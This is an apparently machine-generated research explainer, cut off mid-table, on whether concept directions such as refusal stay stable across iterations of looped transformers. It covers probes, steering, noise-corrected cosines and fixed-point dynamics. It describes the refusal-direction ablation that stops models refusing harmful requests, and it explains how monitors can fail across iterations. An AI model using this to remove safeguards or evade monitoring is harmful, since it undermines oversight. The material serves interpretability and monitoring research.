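# Concept directions across iterations in looped and recurrent-depth transformers

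## Models that reuse their layers, and directions that stand for concepts

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models, represents each input token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a small feedforward network (an MLP), which works on each position separately. The vector at a position, which the layers update, is called the hidden state. In the usual design, every layer has its own weights and runs once per forward pass. A looped or recurrent-depth transformer runs one block of layers several times with the same weights, which gives it the computational depth of a much larger model with fewer parameters.

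Reusing layers goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2019. It has drawn new interest since 2025 because repeated layers let a model work on a problem internally, without writing out the intermediate steps as text. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary transformers of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Internal reasoning is harder to oversee, because a person can read a written chain of thought but needs further tools to interpret a hidden state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) warn of this loss of interpretability and control, and ask for more research on it before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

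Many of the simplest tools for monitoring and steering ordinary transformers rely on concept directions, which are vectors in hidden-state space that correspond to a concept such as refusal, sentiment or the language of a text. These directions are harder to use in a looped model because the same layer produces a new hidden state every time it runs. An iteration is one complete application of the shared block. A vector estimated at the second iteration may or may not stand for the same concept at the fourth, and any attempt to monitor or steer the model with that vector depends on whether it does.

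### The repeated update

A looped model computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e),

where h(t) is the hidden state after t iterations, F is the shared block and e is the encoded input. A standard stack needs a separate function at every step, h(l+1) = F_l(h(l)), each with its own weights. Zhu and colleagues write their model as an ordinary transformer whose whole stack feeds back into itself t times, so that at t = 1 the looped model and the ordinary one are the same thing.

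Looped models differ mostly in what surrounds F. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form. Layers called the prelude run once and turn the token embeddings into e, and a rule sets the starting state. Before each iteration of the shared body, a further step may write e into the state. After the last iteration, layers called the coda, which also run once, decode the result. An Ouro-style model has no prelude, coda or writing step. It starts from the token embeddings and repeats its stack of layers. The input e then drops out of the equation, so the state has to carry whatever the model still needs from the prompt. A Huginn-style model keeps every part and feeds e back in at each iteration, which researchers call input injection.

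*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, whose starting state is random Gaussian noise. To inject e at every iteration, the model joins it end to end with the current state, and a learned matrix maps this double-length vector back to the normal length. Four transformer layers then process the result. Earlier work had found that starting from noise, together with constant injection, stabilises the recurrence and leads it to a steady state that does not depend on the starting point. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues argue that if e entered only at the start, the solution would depend only on its starting conditions.

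### Four open models

Most of the evidence on concept directions in looped models comes from Huginn-0125 and Ouro, which is from ByteDance and several universities. The retrofitted recurrent Llama and Parcae widen the range of designs. McLeish and colleagues made the retrofitted Llama by converting Llama-3.2-1B into a looped model. Parcae, by Prairie and colleagues, comes in several sizes, and the table describes the 770-million-parameter version.

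| Model | Parameters | Prelude + repeated + coda layers | Iterations in training | Input injection | Loop-end supervision | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4B / 2.6B | 0 + 24 + 0 / 0 + 48 + 0 | 4 | no | yes | input and output of each sublayer; the state itself between iterations |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5B | 2 + 4 + 2 | random, mean 32 | yes | no (random depth) | input of each sublayer; the state itself after each sublayer and after each iteration |
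| Retrofitted Llama | 1B | 4 + 6 + 4 | 32 | yes | not listed | input of each sublayer only |
| Parcae | 0.77B | 6 + 6 + 6 | 8 | yes | no (random depth) | input of each sublayer only |

Loop-end supervision means training a model so that its output head can predict the next token from the state at the end of every iteration. Ouro's loss is a weighted sum of the prediction losses at all four iteration ends. The weights come from an exit gate, a trained component that determines after each iteration whether to stop. Huginn's training runs a randomly drawn number of iterations and scores only the final prediction from the coda, with the gradient passing back through only the last eight iterations. Because a run can end at different iterations, Huginn's intermediate states still get some training as inputs to the coda, but the draws cluster somewhat below 32 and very short runs are rare. *Decoding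 Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups Parcae with Huginn in this respect. The architecture summary from Blayney and colleagues doesn't list training losses, so there is a gap for the retrofitted Llama.

The table has a column for normalisation because it affects what happens to a vector added to the hidden state. The retrofitted Llama and Parcae rescale only the input to each attention step or MLP, so within an iteration an added vector stays in the state at full length until later layers write over it. Between iterations it fades, because both models carry the old state forward through a learned matrix that shrinks it when applied repeatedly. This requires the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, to be below 1. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and Parcae's design keeps it under 1. Huginn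 rescales the state itself twice per layer, which also rescales the added vector. Ouro lies in between, since its state can grow freely during an iteration and a normalisation step scales it back before the next one.

With input injection, anything the prelude has extracted from the prompt re-enters the loop through the same matrix at every iteration, so a concept present in the prompt gets the same push each time. Huang and colleagues tested how injection affects performance by training matched models with and without it, at 730 million parameters. In the design with prelude and coda, injection raised the score on BBH-CoT, a reasoning benchmark with worked examples in the prompt, by 6.6 points and the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ by 5.5, but lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 by 3.6. They interpreted these results as better access to the prompt during later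 iterations, but did not measure concept directions.

The released Ouro and Huginn models are not such a matched pair. They differ in injection, supervision, normalisation, training data and the size of the repeated block, so if a direction behaves differently in the two models, that comparison alone does not identify the cause.

### Virtual layers

Comparing states across iterations requires a way to refer to them. Blayney and colleagues count virtual layers, where every execution of a layer counts as one: two layers that run eight times make sixteen. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number them as follows (the lens of their title is a linear map from one virtual layer to a later one):

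Ouro-2.6B: v = 48 × iteration + layer

Huginn-0125: v = 2 + 4 × iteration + layer

Iteration and layer indices both start at zero, and Huginn's layer index covers only the four repeated layers. Ouro-2.6B has 192 virtual layers, and its four iterations end at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. Layer 20 of the repeated block appears at virtual layers 20, 68, 116 and 164. In Huginn with 16 iterations, the prelude occupies virtual layers 0 and 1, the loop occupies 2 to 65, and the coda occupies 66 and 67.

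The bookkeeping matters because ordinary software for recording activations stores only one state per layer. On a looped model, each iteration overwrites the last, so the researcher gets only the final iteration and no warning that the others are missing. Wang and Reid had to write an adapter that treats each execution of a layer as a separate layer.

Successive runs of the same layer are 48 layer executions apart in Ouro-2.6B and 4 apart in Huginn. If a direction changed more per iteration in Ouro, the extra distance alone might explain it, so Wang and Reid compare the models at matched distances.

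### Estimating a direction and using it

Researchers use concept directions both to read a model's hidden state and to write to it. A reading direction is a vector whose dot product with the hidden state indicates whether the concept is present. A writing direction is a vector that researchers add to the hidden state to make the model act as if the concept were present. The best vector for reading a concept may not be the best one for writing it.

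The simplest estimate is the difference in means. One runs the model on prompts that involve the concept and on prompts that do not, averages the hidden states within each group, and subtracts:

d = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept).

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference at every layer and at every token position that follows the instruction in the chat format. This gave them one candidate vector per layer and position. They tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and chose one that stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

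In a looped model, the procedure has a third index, the iteration. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, which gives 192 virtual layers at which to take the difference and four times as many candidate vectors. The selection step would return the vector that works best, whichever iteration it came from, but would not show whether the corresponding vectors at the other iterations point the same way.

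The other common way to estimate a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes hidden states as input, while the model stays frozen. Training finds weights w and an offset b such that w · h + b is high for hidden states h with the concept and low for those without it, and w is then the direction. Blayney and colleagues trained a probe at every virtual layer of their models to produce one score for how likely a candidate answer to a question was to be right, which is a broader target than a single concept. Each probe took as input the hidden state averaged over all tokens of the question and answer.

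A linear probe and a difference in means can give different directions on the same data. Suppose the two groups of states form Gaussian clouds with the same elongated shape, described by a covariance matrix S. The best linear classifier then points along S⁻¹ times the difference in means, which gives less weight to dimensions with a lot of irrelevant variation. The plain difference ignores this variation, but it has an advantage for editing states because adding it moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other. Adding a probe's weight vector is not guaranteed to do this. The two directions can become more or less similar from one iteration to the next, because the spread of the states may change even if the difference in means does not.

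Two interventions recur throughout this literature. One adds the direction with a strength a:

h ← h + a d.

The other projects it out, for a direction d of length one:

h ← h − (h · d) d.

After the second operation, the dot product of h with d is zero. Arditi and colleagues added their vector only at the layer it came from but projected it out at every layer, and they did both at all token positions. They also showed that replacing each matrix W that writes into the hidden state with W − d dᵀW has the same effect as the projection. On a looped model, this edit would remove the same d in every iteration, so it assumes that the concept's direction doesn't change between iterations.

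Arditi and colleagues used these methods to show that refusal depends on a single direction in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. It computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as a person, in two standard models, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions differ. The cosine similarity between two of them (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and about −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusal. Even so, steering along any of the eleven gave nearly the same trade-off between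 refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The choice of direction instead changed how the model phrased its refusal. Projecting out the safety direction also worked poorly in Llama, which Joad and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundant internal paths.

The single direction reported in 2024 looks more like one of several directions that act on a common mechanism. This is a reason not to rely on angles alone in looped models. If vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between them can steer a standard model almost identically, then a cosine of 0.5 between directions from different iterations would not prove that a steering vector has stopped working.

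### Constant, turning or settling

Let d(t) be the direction of a concept at a given layer of the block in iteration t. The direction may be constant, so that one vector works at every iteration. It may keep turning, so that each iteration needs its own vector, and a vector from iteration 2 may be useless or harmful at iteration 4. Or it may settle, changing over the early iterations and then staying the same. Settling is a natural guess where the hidden states converge, as Blayney and colleagues found for Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae but not for Ouro. The difference matters most for models that choose their depth at run time. A constant direction would work at any depth, and a settled one at any depth past the early iterations, but a direction that keeps turning would have no usable vector at iterations where it hadn't been measured.

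Zhu and colleagues describe two views of looped models in the literature, and these lead to different expectations about concept directions. On the first view, a looped model is a deeper network that reuses weights to save memory. Layer 20 in the third iteration is then just the layer at depth 116, and its directions are no more likely to match those at depth 20 than they would be in an ordinary network of that depth. On the second view, the model is one program run repeatedly, and each iteration refines the previous result. The hidden state then resembles a working memory that the same code must read again on the next pass, so its contents should keep the same format.

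Liu and colleagues take the second view further, arguing that the intermediate states lie in the same representation space as the final state because the block is the same each time. One version of their decoding method relies on this. It subtracts an early state from the final one and adds a multiple of the difference to the final state before the coda. On the 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae, using the state after the first iteration raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.85 points. On Huginn, using a very early state lowered the average by 0.58 points, and the best result, a gain of 0.83 points, came from using the state after the sixth iteration. They attribute this to noise left over from the random start. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that states from different iterations are not all interchangeable, even though the same weights produce them. The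 method also uses only states at the ends of iterations, so it provides no evidence about the layers in the middle of the block.

A concept's direction can change between iterations even though the weights stay the same. For example, if the hidden state has two dimensions and F rotates it by 30 degrees at each iteration, two groups of states that initially differ along the horizontal axis will differ along the vertical axis after three iterations. A probe trained on the initial states can then no longer distinguish the groups.

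Real blocks add a further difficulty because they are nonlinear. An MLP neuron that is active in one iteration may be inactive in the next, and the attention pattern also depends on the states. The same weights therefore act as a different local transformation each time the state changes. Ouro is the clearest example. Its first iteration starts from raw token embeddings, and every later one starts from a state that training has made readable as a prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues observed that the early layers of later iterations move the state back out of this next-token form. Wang and Reid describe the same process as decoding and re-encoding, and conclude that successive iterations exchange information through token-like states instead of keeping the same internal vectors.

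Shared weights give some reason to expect a concept's direction to stay partly the same across iterations. Each MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input with the same weight vector in every iteration, so a concept's direction must keep some component along that vector to activate the neuron each time. Blayney and colleagues found evidence that layers repeat much of their work. A layer's attention pattern most resembles its own pattern in other iterations, and this held even for Ouro over eight iterations. But a hidden state has thousands of dimensions (5,280 in Huginn), so most of a concept's direction can change while the concept still activates the neurons that respond to it.

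## What it means for a direction to be the same at two iterations

Suppose a researcher has estimated a direction for one concept at iterations 2 and 4 of a looped model. There are four common ways to check whether the two directions are the same. The researcher can take the cosine similarity of the two vectors, train a probe at each iteration and test it at the other, or compare two subspaces if the concept takes up several dimensions. The researcher can also add the vector from iteration 2 to the state at iteration 4 and see whether the model behaves as it does with the vector estimated at iteration 4. The results can disagree because each test is also affected by things other than a change of direction.

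### Cosine similarity and noise

Every estimated direction is the true direction plus an error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so they make two estimates look less alike than the true directions are.

Take a true direction of length 1 that doesn't change at all between the iterations. The estimate at iteration 2 has an error of length 2, and the estimate at iteration 4 has an error of length 0.5. By Pythagoras, the estimates have lengths √(1 + 4) = √5 and √(1 + 0.25) = √1.25. Only the true direction contributes to their dot product, which is 1, so

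cosine = 1 / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.4.

Estimation error alone can account for the observed cosine of 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. Repeating each estimate on fresh prompts shows how large the error is. Two estimates from iteration 2 have a cosine of 1/5 = 0.2 with each other, and two from iteration 4 have a cosine of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the direction is constant, the expected cosine between the iterations is the geometric mean of these values, √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Dividing the observed cosine by the expected one gives a corrected cosine of 1.

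Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the size of this effect when the direction is a difference in means. Let n be the number of prompts per group, d the number of dimensions, and ρ the distance between the group means divided by the standard deviation of the states in a single dimension. Two estimates from separate halves of the data then have an expected cosine of about

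1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Varshney measured a ρ of 33 to 61 for harmful against harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a standard transformer. With 256 prompts per group, agreement between the halves was 0.98 to 0.99, so noise hardly matters for a contrast this strong, though it matters a great deal for a weak one. The errors in the example above would arise in Ouro-2.6B, which has 2,048 dimensions, with 1,024 prompts per group if the groups were 1 standard deviation apart at iteration 2 and 4 standard deviations apart at iteration 4.

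Varshney tested whether a refusal direction survives quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. The cosine between the direction in the full-precision model and the one in a 4-bit copy was 0.965. Repeat estimates within the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005 across random splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. A cosine as high as 0.965 can therefore reflect a real change, even though noise alone can lower a cosine to 0.4. The comparison also needs repeat estimates from each model, or from each iteration of a looped model, because one may be noisier than the other.

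If vectors spread evenly over all dimensions, the cosines between unrelated random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions. A cosine of 0.4 between the two estimates would then be far too large to be chance. But when a few dimensions dominate the hidden state, unrelated directions will have cosines further from zero, and directions estimated from shuffled labels give a safer baseline.

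The correction works only if the errors are independent, and using the same prompts at both iterations can break this assumption. If the prompts with the concept happen to be longer, for example, prompt length affects both estimates and makes them more alike. The corrected cosine can then exceed 1. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a similar correction for the internal scores behind two observers' choices, and also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. In a looped model, a simple precaution is to estimate each direction from a different half of the prompts.

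Correcting for noise can fail when the estimates are very noisy. The ordinary correction for correlations divides by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities. In simulations, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that this product was often zero or negative when reliability was low, so the correction could not be computed. If repeat estimates within an iteration barely agree above chance, the researcher needs more prompts before drawing any conclusion about whether the direction turned between iterations.

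### Moving a probe in both directions

Probe transfer tests whether a classifier trained at one iteration still works at another. Neuroscientists run the same test on brain recordings, training a decoder at one moment and applying it at others. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* gives a useful criterion for a real difference: each decoder works at its own moment, but neither works at the other's. Requiring failure both ways matters because noise alone can cause failure one way.

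The example with 1,024 prompts per group shows how. The true direction is identical at both iterations, and the groups are 1 standard deviation apart at iteration 2 and 4 apart at iteration 4. If each probe uses the estimated difference in means, with a threshold halfway between the groups, the expected accuracies are:

| Probe trained at | Accuracy at iteration 2 | Accuracy at iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|
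| Iteration 2 | 59% | 81% |
| Iteration 4 | 67% | 96% |

At iteration 2, the probe trained at iteration 4 beats the one trained at iteration 2 by 8 points, because it is a better estimate of the same direction. At iteration 4, the iteration-2 probe falls 15 points short of the one trained there, so a researcher who only moved probes forward might conclude that the encoding had changed. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a lopsided result in Ouro and interpreted it as a sign that the signal is weak in the first iteration. Kirin lists other possible causes: changes in scale or covariance, components that exist in only one iteration, and probes that trained too briefly.

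Covariance is the least obvious of these. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that failed transfer shows a different format only if the noise is stable. Suppose the group means differ by (1, 1) at both iterations. At iteration 2, the states have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, so the best probe weights both dimensions equally. At iteration 4, the standard deviation in the second dimension rises to 3. The best weights are now proportional to (1, 1/9), and the old probe gets only 60% of the new one's separation, even though the difference between the group means is the same.

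A code can also change while the content it represents stays fixed. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* trained classifiers at each time step of a network model to tell whether the model's input was animate. Classifiers from early steps worked only at neighbouring steps. Those from later steps worked over a wider window but still failed on the early states. The transfer was uneven here too, but a weak early signal alone can't explain the failure between early and late steps, because it occurred in both directions.

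A probe can also transfer well even though the direction has rotated. If the groups are 4 standard deviations apart, a probe pointing in the right direction is 98% accurate, and one that is 60 degrees off is still 84% accurate. High accuracy after transfer shows that the old direction is still useful, which may be enough for monitoring, but not that the direction is unchanged.

### Subspaces and interventions

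A concept with many possible values, such as the language of a text, usually needs more than one dimension. To compare its k-dimensional subspaces at two iterations, one can choose k perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The overlap is the sum of the squared dot products between every vector in one set and every vector in the other, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about k/d for random ones, where d is the dimension of the full space, so 32 dimensions out of 2,048 give 0.016. Wang and Reid report the same random baseline for the main subspaces of their lens maps in Ouro, whose overlap across iterations was 0.83 to 0.86.

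High overlap between two subspaces doesn't mean that the individual directions match. Suppose iteration 2 represents French along one axis and German along another, and iteration 4 swaps them. The subspaces are identical, but the direction that represents French at iteration 2 represents German at iteration 4. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because the smaller dimensions of an estimated subspace are often mostly noise.

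An intervention tests whether the model's later computation responds to the vector, which a probe cannot establish, but the result also depends on the iteration at which the vector is injected. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, injected concept vectors into Ouro and found that the model could report and name them mainly when the injection was in the final iteration. A vector that works at iteration 4 but not at iteration 2 may therefore have the right direction at both. A fair comparison injects three vectors at the same iteration and strength: one from that iteration, one from another iteration and a random one.

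The random vector is more than a formality. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, studied a small looped model that answers questions by chaining facts stored in its weights. Each question gives a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to work out the entities in between. At one token position, they took the part of the hidden state that identifies the current entity and replaced it with the same part from a donor question. Formally, with P projecting onto the directions that a probe uses to identify entities,

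h ← h + P(h_donor − h).

Replacing the entity subspace made the model give the donor's answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the iteration. At the first iteration, however, replacing a random subspace of the same dimension, with the change scaled to the same size, produced the donor's answer in 51% of cases. The first-iteration result is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem without this control. From the second iteration to the fifth, replacing the entity subspace produced the donor's answer 68 to 82 percentage points more often than replacing the random one.

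Even if a direction from one iteration steers the model successfully at another in a well-controlled test, the concept's direction may have rotated between the two. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions that had cosines of around 0.5 with each other and found that they steered almost identically.

### Reading and writing directions can separate

The four tests can also disagree because some use reading directions and others use writing directions, which respond differently when the state changes. Suppose that between two iterations, a linear map M turns every state h into Mh. Adding a vector v before the map has the same effect as adding Mv after it, because

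M(h + v) = Mh + Mv.

So a writing direction v becomes Mv. A reading direction w has to give the same score as before, which means that the new direction w′ must satisfy w′ · (Mh) = w · h for every h. The solution is

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw,

the inverse transpose of M times w. If M doubles the first dimension, the writing direction doubles there as well, while the reading direction has to halve to keep the score the same.

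For example, let M = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first dimension and leaves the second unchanged, and let both directions start at (1, 1). After one iteration, the writing direction is (2, 1) and the reading direction is (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 2 / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.8. After four iterations of the same map, they are (16, 1) and (0.0625, 1), with a cosine of 0.12. Both are still correct, because adding the writing direction still makes the change that v made originally, and the reading direction still gives the original score. If M is a rotation, its inverse transpose is M itself, so the two directions remain identical.

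A difference in means follows the rule for writing directions, because the means pass through M, while the weights of the best linear classifier follow the rule for reading directions, because they also depend on the covariance of the states, which M changes. Two researchers comparing the same pair of iterations could therefore report different cosines if one uses mean differences and the other uses classifier weights.

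Wang and Reid use the reading rule to find their lens directions, then use the same directions both to read the state and to change it. The direction for a word at a given virtual layer is Jᵀu, where u is the output head's vector for that word and J is the lens, their average linear map from that layer to a later one. The dot product of the state with Jᵀu predicts the word's score at the later layer. For a change of a given size, moving the state along Jᵀu also raises that predicted score the most. However, J maps an added Jᵀu to JJᵀu at the later layer, which generally differs from u. Since real blocks are nonlinear, a single linear map only approximates their effect.

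The angle between a reading direction and a writing direction therefore doesn't determine whether the reading direction can steer the model or the writing direction can detect the concept. Kirin makes a similar point after finding that steering Ouro along directions derived from correctness probes gave no consistent improvement.

### Five changes that look alike

A direction from one iteration can perform badly at another for at least five reasons. The table lists how each affects a probe carried over from the earlier iteration. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

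| What changes | True cosine between mean differences | Old probe, old threshold | Old probe, AUROC | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean: every state moves by the same vector | 1 | can fail | unchanged | works as before |
| The scale: every state grows or shrinks by the same factor | 1 | can fail | unchanged | works as before |
| The strength of the signal: the groups move closer together or further apart relative to their spread | 1 | worse or better | worse or better | worse or better |
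| The code: the concept's direction turns | below 1 | worse | worse | can work as before |
| The content: the state now represents something else | depends on the labels | worse with the old labels | worse with the old labels | works with new labels |

Varshney tested two of these cases on artificial data. Shifting all the scores by a constant left the AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, which is close to guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% when the signal became weaker. A monitor can therefore have a stable AUROC across iterations and still fail in use if it applies one threshold to all of them.

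Scale also matters for steering. If the state becomes three times as long while the added vector keeps its length, the vector has a smaller relative effect. The direction would then seem to have stopped working, although only the steering strength needs adjusting.

### Changed content and changed code

The last row of the table is the hardest to rule out, and a pointer-following task makes it easier to picture. The prompt lists arrows between numbered nodes in a random order and asks which node one reaches from node 3 after four steps. Say the correct path is 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, and the model takes one step per iteration. We can write the hidden state as

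h(t) = C(t)x(t) + everything else,

where x(t) marks the node that the model has reached and the matrix C(t) contains one vector for each node. After the first iteration the state contains the vector for node 11, and after the second it contains the vector for node 6. The state changes every time, even if C never does.

Whether a probe transfers here depends on how the researcher labels the data. If the label is the first node on the path, a probe trained after iteration 1 will fail at iteration 3 because the model has moved on to node 2. This failure doesn't mean the code has changed, since the code changes only when C does. If the label is the current node, a single probe works at every iteration as long as C is constant.

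Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped transformers on this task, using 16 nodes. In a model with four layers and eight iterations, they applied the output head after each iteration, although training had used it only after the last one. For a path of eight steps, the head gave the node for step t after iteration t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at step 4 to 1.00 at step 7. Since the head is the same each time, at least the part of the code that it uses must stay roughly constant across iterations.

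Once the model had passed a node, the output head never gave it a probability above 0.10, but linear probes could still decode it for about two more iterations. This suggests that once a node is no longer the current one, its code changes to a form that the head doesn't use. The evidence is limited because the output head tracked every step in only one training run for each number of iterations, and because Sesodia and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and step. Separate probes show that the information is available, but not that its direction stays the same.

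The one-step-per-iteration schedule isn't guaranteed either. In *Inside the Loop*, models with fewer iterations than steps took several steps in one iteration. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that even a single model advanced mainly one node per iteration on some paths and mainly two on others. Labelling every state after iteration 3 with the third node would then group states with different contents, and a constant code would appear to change. Their models also stayed at the final node once they reached it, so a state that stops changing may only mean that the model has finished.

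Hidden states also contain more than the current node. Wu and colleagues froze a model and trained linear maps to adjust its state just before one extra iteration. One map made the model advance by one node, raising accuracy from 48% to nearly 100%, and another made it advance by two, with 98% accuracy. The starting state and the block were the same both times, so something in the adjusted state determines which step the block carries out. Comparing whole states across iterations would mix this control signal with the code for the node.

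The best evidence for an interchangeable code comes from a second experiment by Massoli and colleagues. They again replaced the entity part of the state, this time with one from a question that had reached the same entity through different relations and had the same relations left to follow. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. Swapping in a different entity had usually changed the answer, so the answer depends on which entity the state encodes and hardly at all on the relations used to reach it. However, the experiment compared different routes at matched stages of the computation, so it did not test whether a vector from one iteration works at another.

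For most concepts in ordinary text, nobody knows what the model should represent after each iteration. A researcher can choose a property that the prompt fixes, such as whether a request is harmful, but the labels may still match different concepts at different iterations. An early state might represent that the request is harmful, and a later one that the reply will begin with an apology. Both would separate the same two groups of prompts, so a low cosine between the mean differences at the two iterations could reflect two different concepts.

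### Which positions to compare

"The same position at another iteration" can mean several things. The most direct match is by physical layer, for example layer 20 of Ouro-2.6B in each of its four iterations. These positions use the same weights, but the amount of computation before and after them differs greatly. They are 171, 123, 75 and 27 layer executions from the final output, though each is 27 from the end of its own iteration.

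Matching by total depth is useful when two runs have different lengths. In Huginn, iteration 12 of a 16-iteration run has the same depth as iteration 12 of a 32-iteration run, but it is as far from the end of the loop as iteration 28 of the longer run. If a concept's direction depends on how much processing has already taken place, iterations should be matched by depth. For an intervention, it may be necessary to match them by distance to the end of the loop, because the effect has to last until the output.

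The choice of target for a lens map can change whether a direction appears to be the same at two iterations. Wang and Reid compared lens maps from the same physical layer of Ouro in different iterations. The maps were no more similar than average when they all mapped to the final output, but very similar when each mapped to the end of its own iteration.

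## How repeated application can fix or turn a direction

Applying a function repeatedly to its own output often leads to a state that stops changing, and the concept directions in that state must then stop changing too. But if a researcher adds a vector to the settled state, that vector can still shrink, grow or turn from one iteration to the next.

### From settled states to a settled direction

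The argument starts from the premise that, for each input, the state at a given layer approaches a fixed point h*. Models that solve directly for an equilibrium satisfy this by design. A difference in means consists of averages of such states, so if the states in both groups settle, the difference d(t) settles as well, at

d* = mean(h* with concept) − mean(h* without concept).

If d* is not zero, the direction of d(t) approaches the direction of d*. Similarly, a linear probe retrained at every iteration settles because its training data stop changing.

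How soon the direction settles depends on the concept's strength. If every state is within a distance r of its fixed point, d(t) is within 2r of d*, and the angle between them is at most arcsin(2r/|d*|). For r = 1, the direction can be off by up to 12 degrees if d* has length 10, and by up to 53 degrees if it has length 2.5. The direction of a weak concept can therefore still be uncertain when the states look settled.

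In some loops without input injection, d* is zero. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses loops that receive no further input after the start. If such a loop has a fixed point that attracts nearby states, those states all converge to it regardless of which inputs produced them, so the difference between prompts with and without a concept shrinks to zero. Input injection avoids this because each input e gives its own function F(·, e), which can have its own fixed point.

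Even where d* is large, the argument only shows that the direction is constant at one layer. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole block has reached a fixed point, each layer inside it has reached one too, and these points can differ. Suppose a block has three layers, with L3(L2(L1(x))) = x, and let y = L1(x). Applying L1 to both sides gives L1(L3(L2(y))) = y. The state after the first layer, y, therefore also returns to itself after one full round, but it can differ from x. Once Huginn has settled, it can therefore have four constant directions for the same concept, one for each repeated layer, and the argument doesn't show that they are parallel.

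The direction can also differ between prompts. If a concept moves the fixed point by (1, 0) in one prompt and by (0, 1) in another, the average shift is (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees away from both. The average describes neither prompt well, even though all three vectors are constant across iterations.

This argument applies only once the state has settled, so it doesn't cover the early iterations. In Ouro-1.4B, the first iteration looks quite different from the others. In *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, Li (2026) examined the inputs to one MLP matrix in the first layer. In the first iteration, no other direction had even a thousandth of the strongest direction's energy. In each of the three later iterations, between 974 and 1,194 directions passed that threshold.

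Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once a loop has reached a fixed point, all features read from its states agree between iterations by construction. They trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple bit-string tasks until each model was perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, but none of the similarity measures between iterations was clearly related to it. If a probe transfers perfectly between iterations 25 and 30 of a settled Huginn, that only confirms that the state has stopped changing, so the informative comparisons involve iterations before it settles.

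When that happens can depend on the token. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to compute the running product of a sequence of permutations at every position. Each iteration extended the correct part of the sequence by a constant number of positions. When training allowed as many iterations as there were positions, each iteration added exactly one, so the last answer in a sequence of 32 became correct only around iteration 32. An average over all tokens at iteration 16 would therefore mix finished and unfinished positions.

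### How a settled state responds to a push

Near a fixed point, simple algebra describes what happens to a small change. Let J be the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state, and let B contain the derivatives with respect to e. If the state is δ(t) away from its fixed point and the input changes by Δe, one iteration gives approximately

δ(t+1) = J δ(t) + B Δe.

A concept in the prompt changes the input for the whole run, so the displacement settles where δ = Jδ + BΔe, which gives

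δ = (I − J)⁻¹ B Δe.

Averaged over prompts, this is the d* of the convergence argument. If a researcher instead adds a vector v to the state once, its effect after m more iterations is

Jᵐ v.

If the researcher adds v after every iteration, the effects accumulate to

v + Jv + J²v + … = (I − J)⁻¹ v.

These results require the spectral radius of J to be below 1, so that Jᵐ shrinks to zero. The state here includes all token positions, so J also covers the effect of a write at one token on later tokens.

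Suppose that J halves a two-dimensional vector and turns it by 60 degrees, and that v has length 1.

| Iterations after the first write | Single write: length | Single write: angle | Repeated write: length | Repeated write: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60° | 1.32 | 19° |
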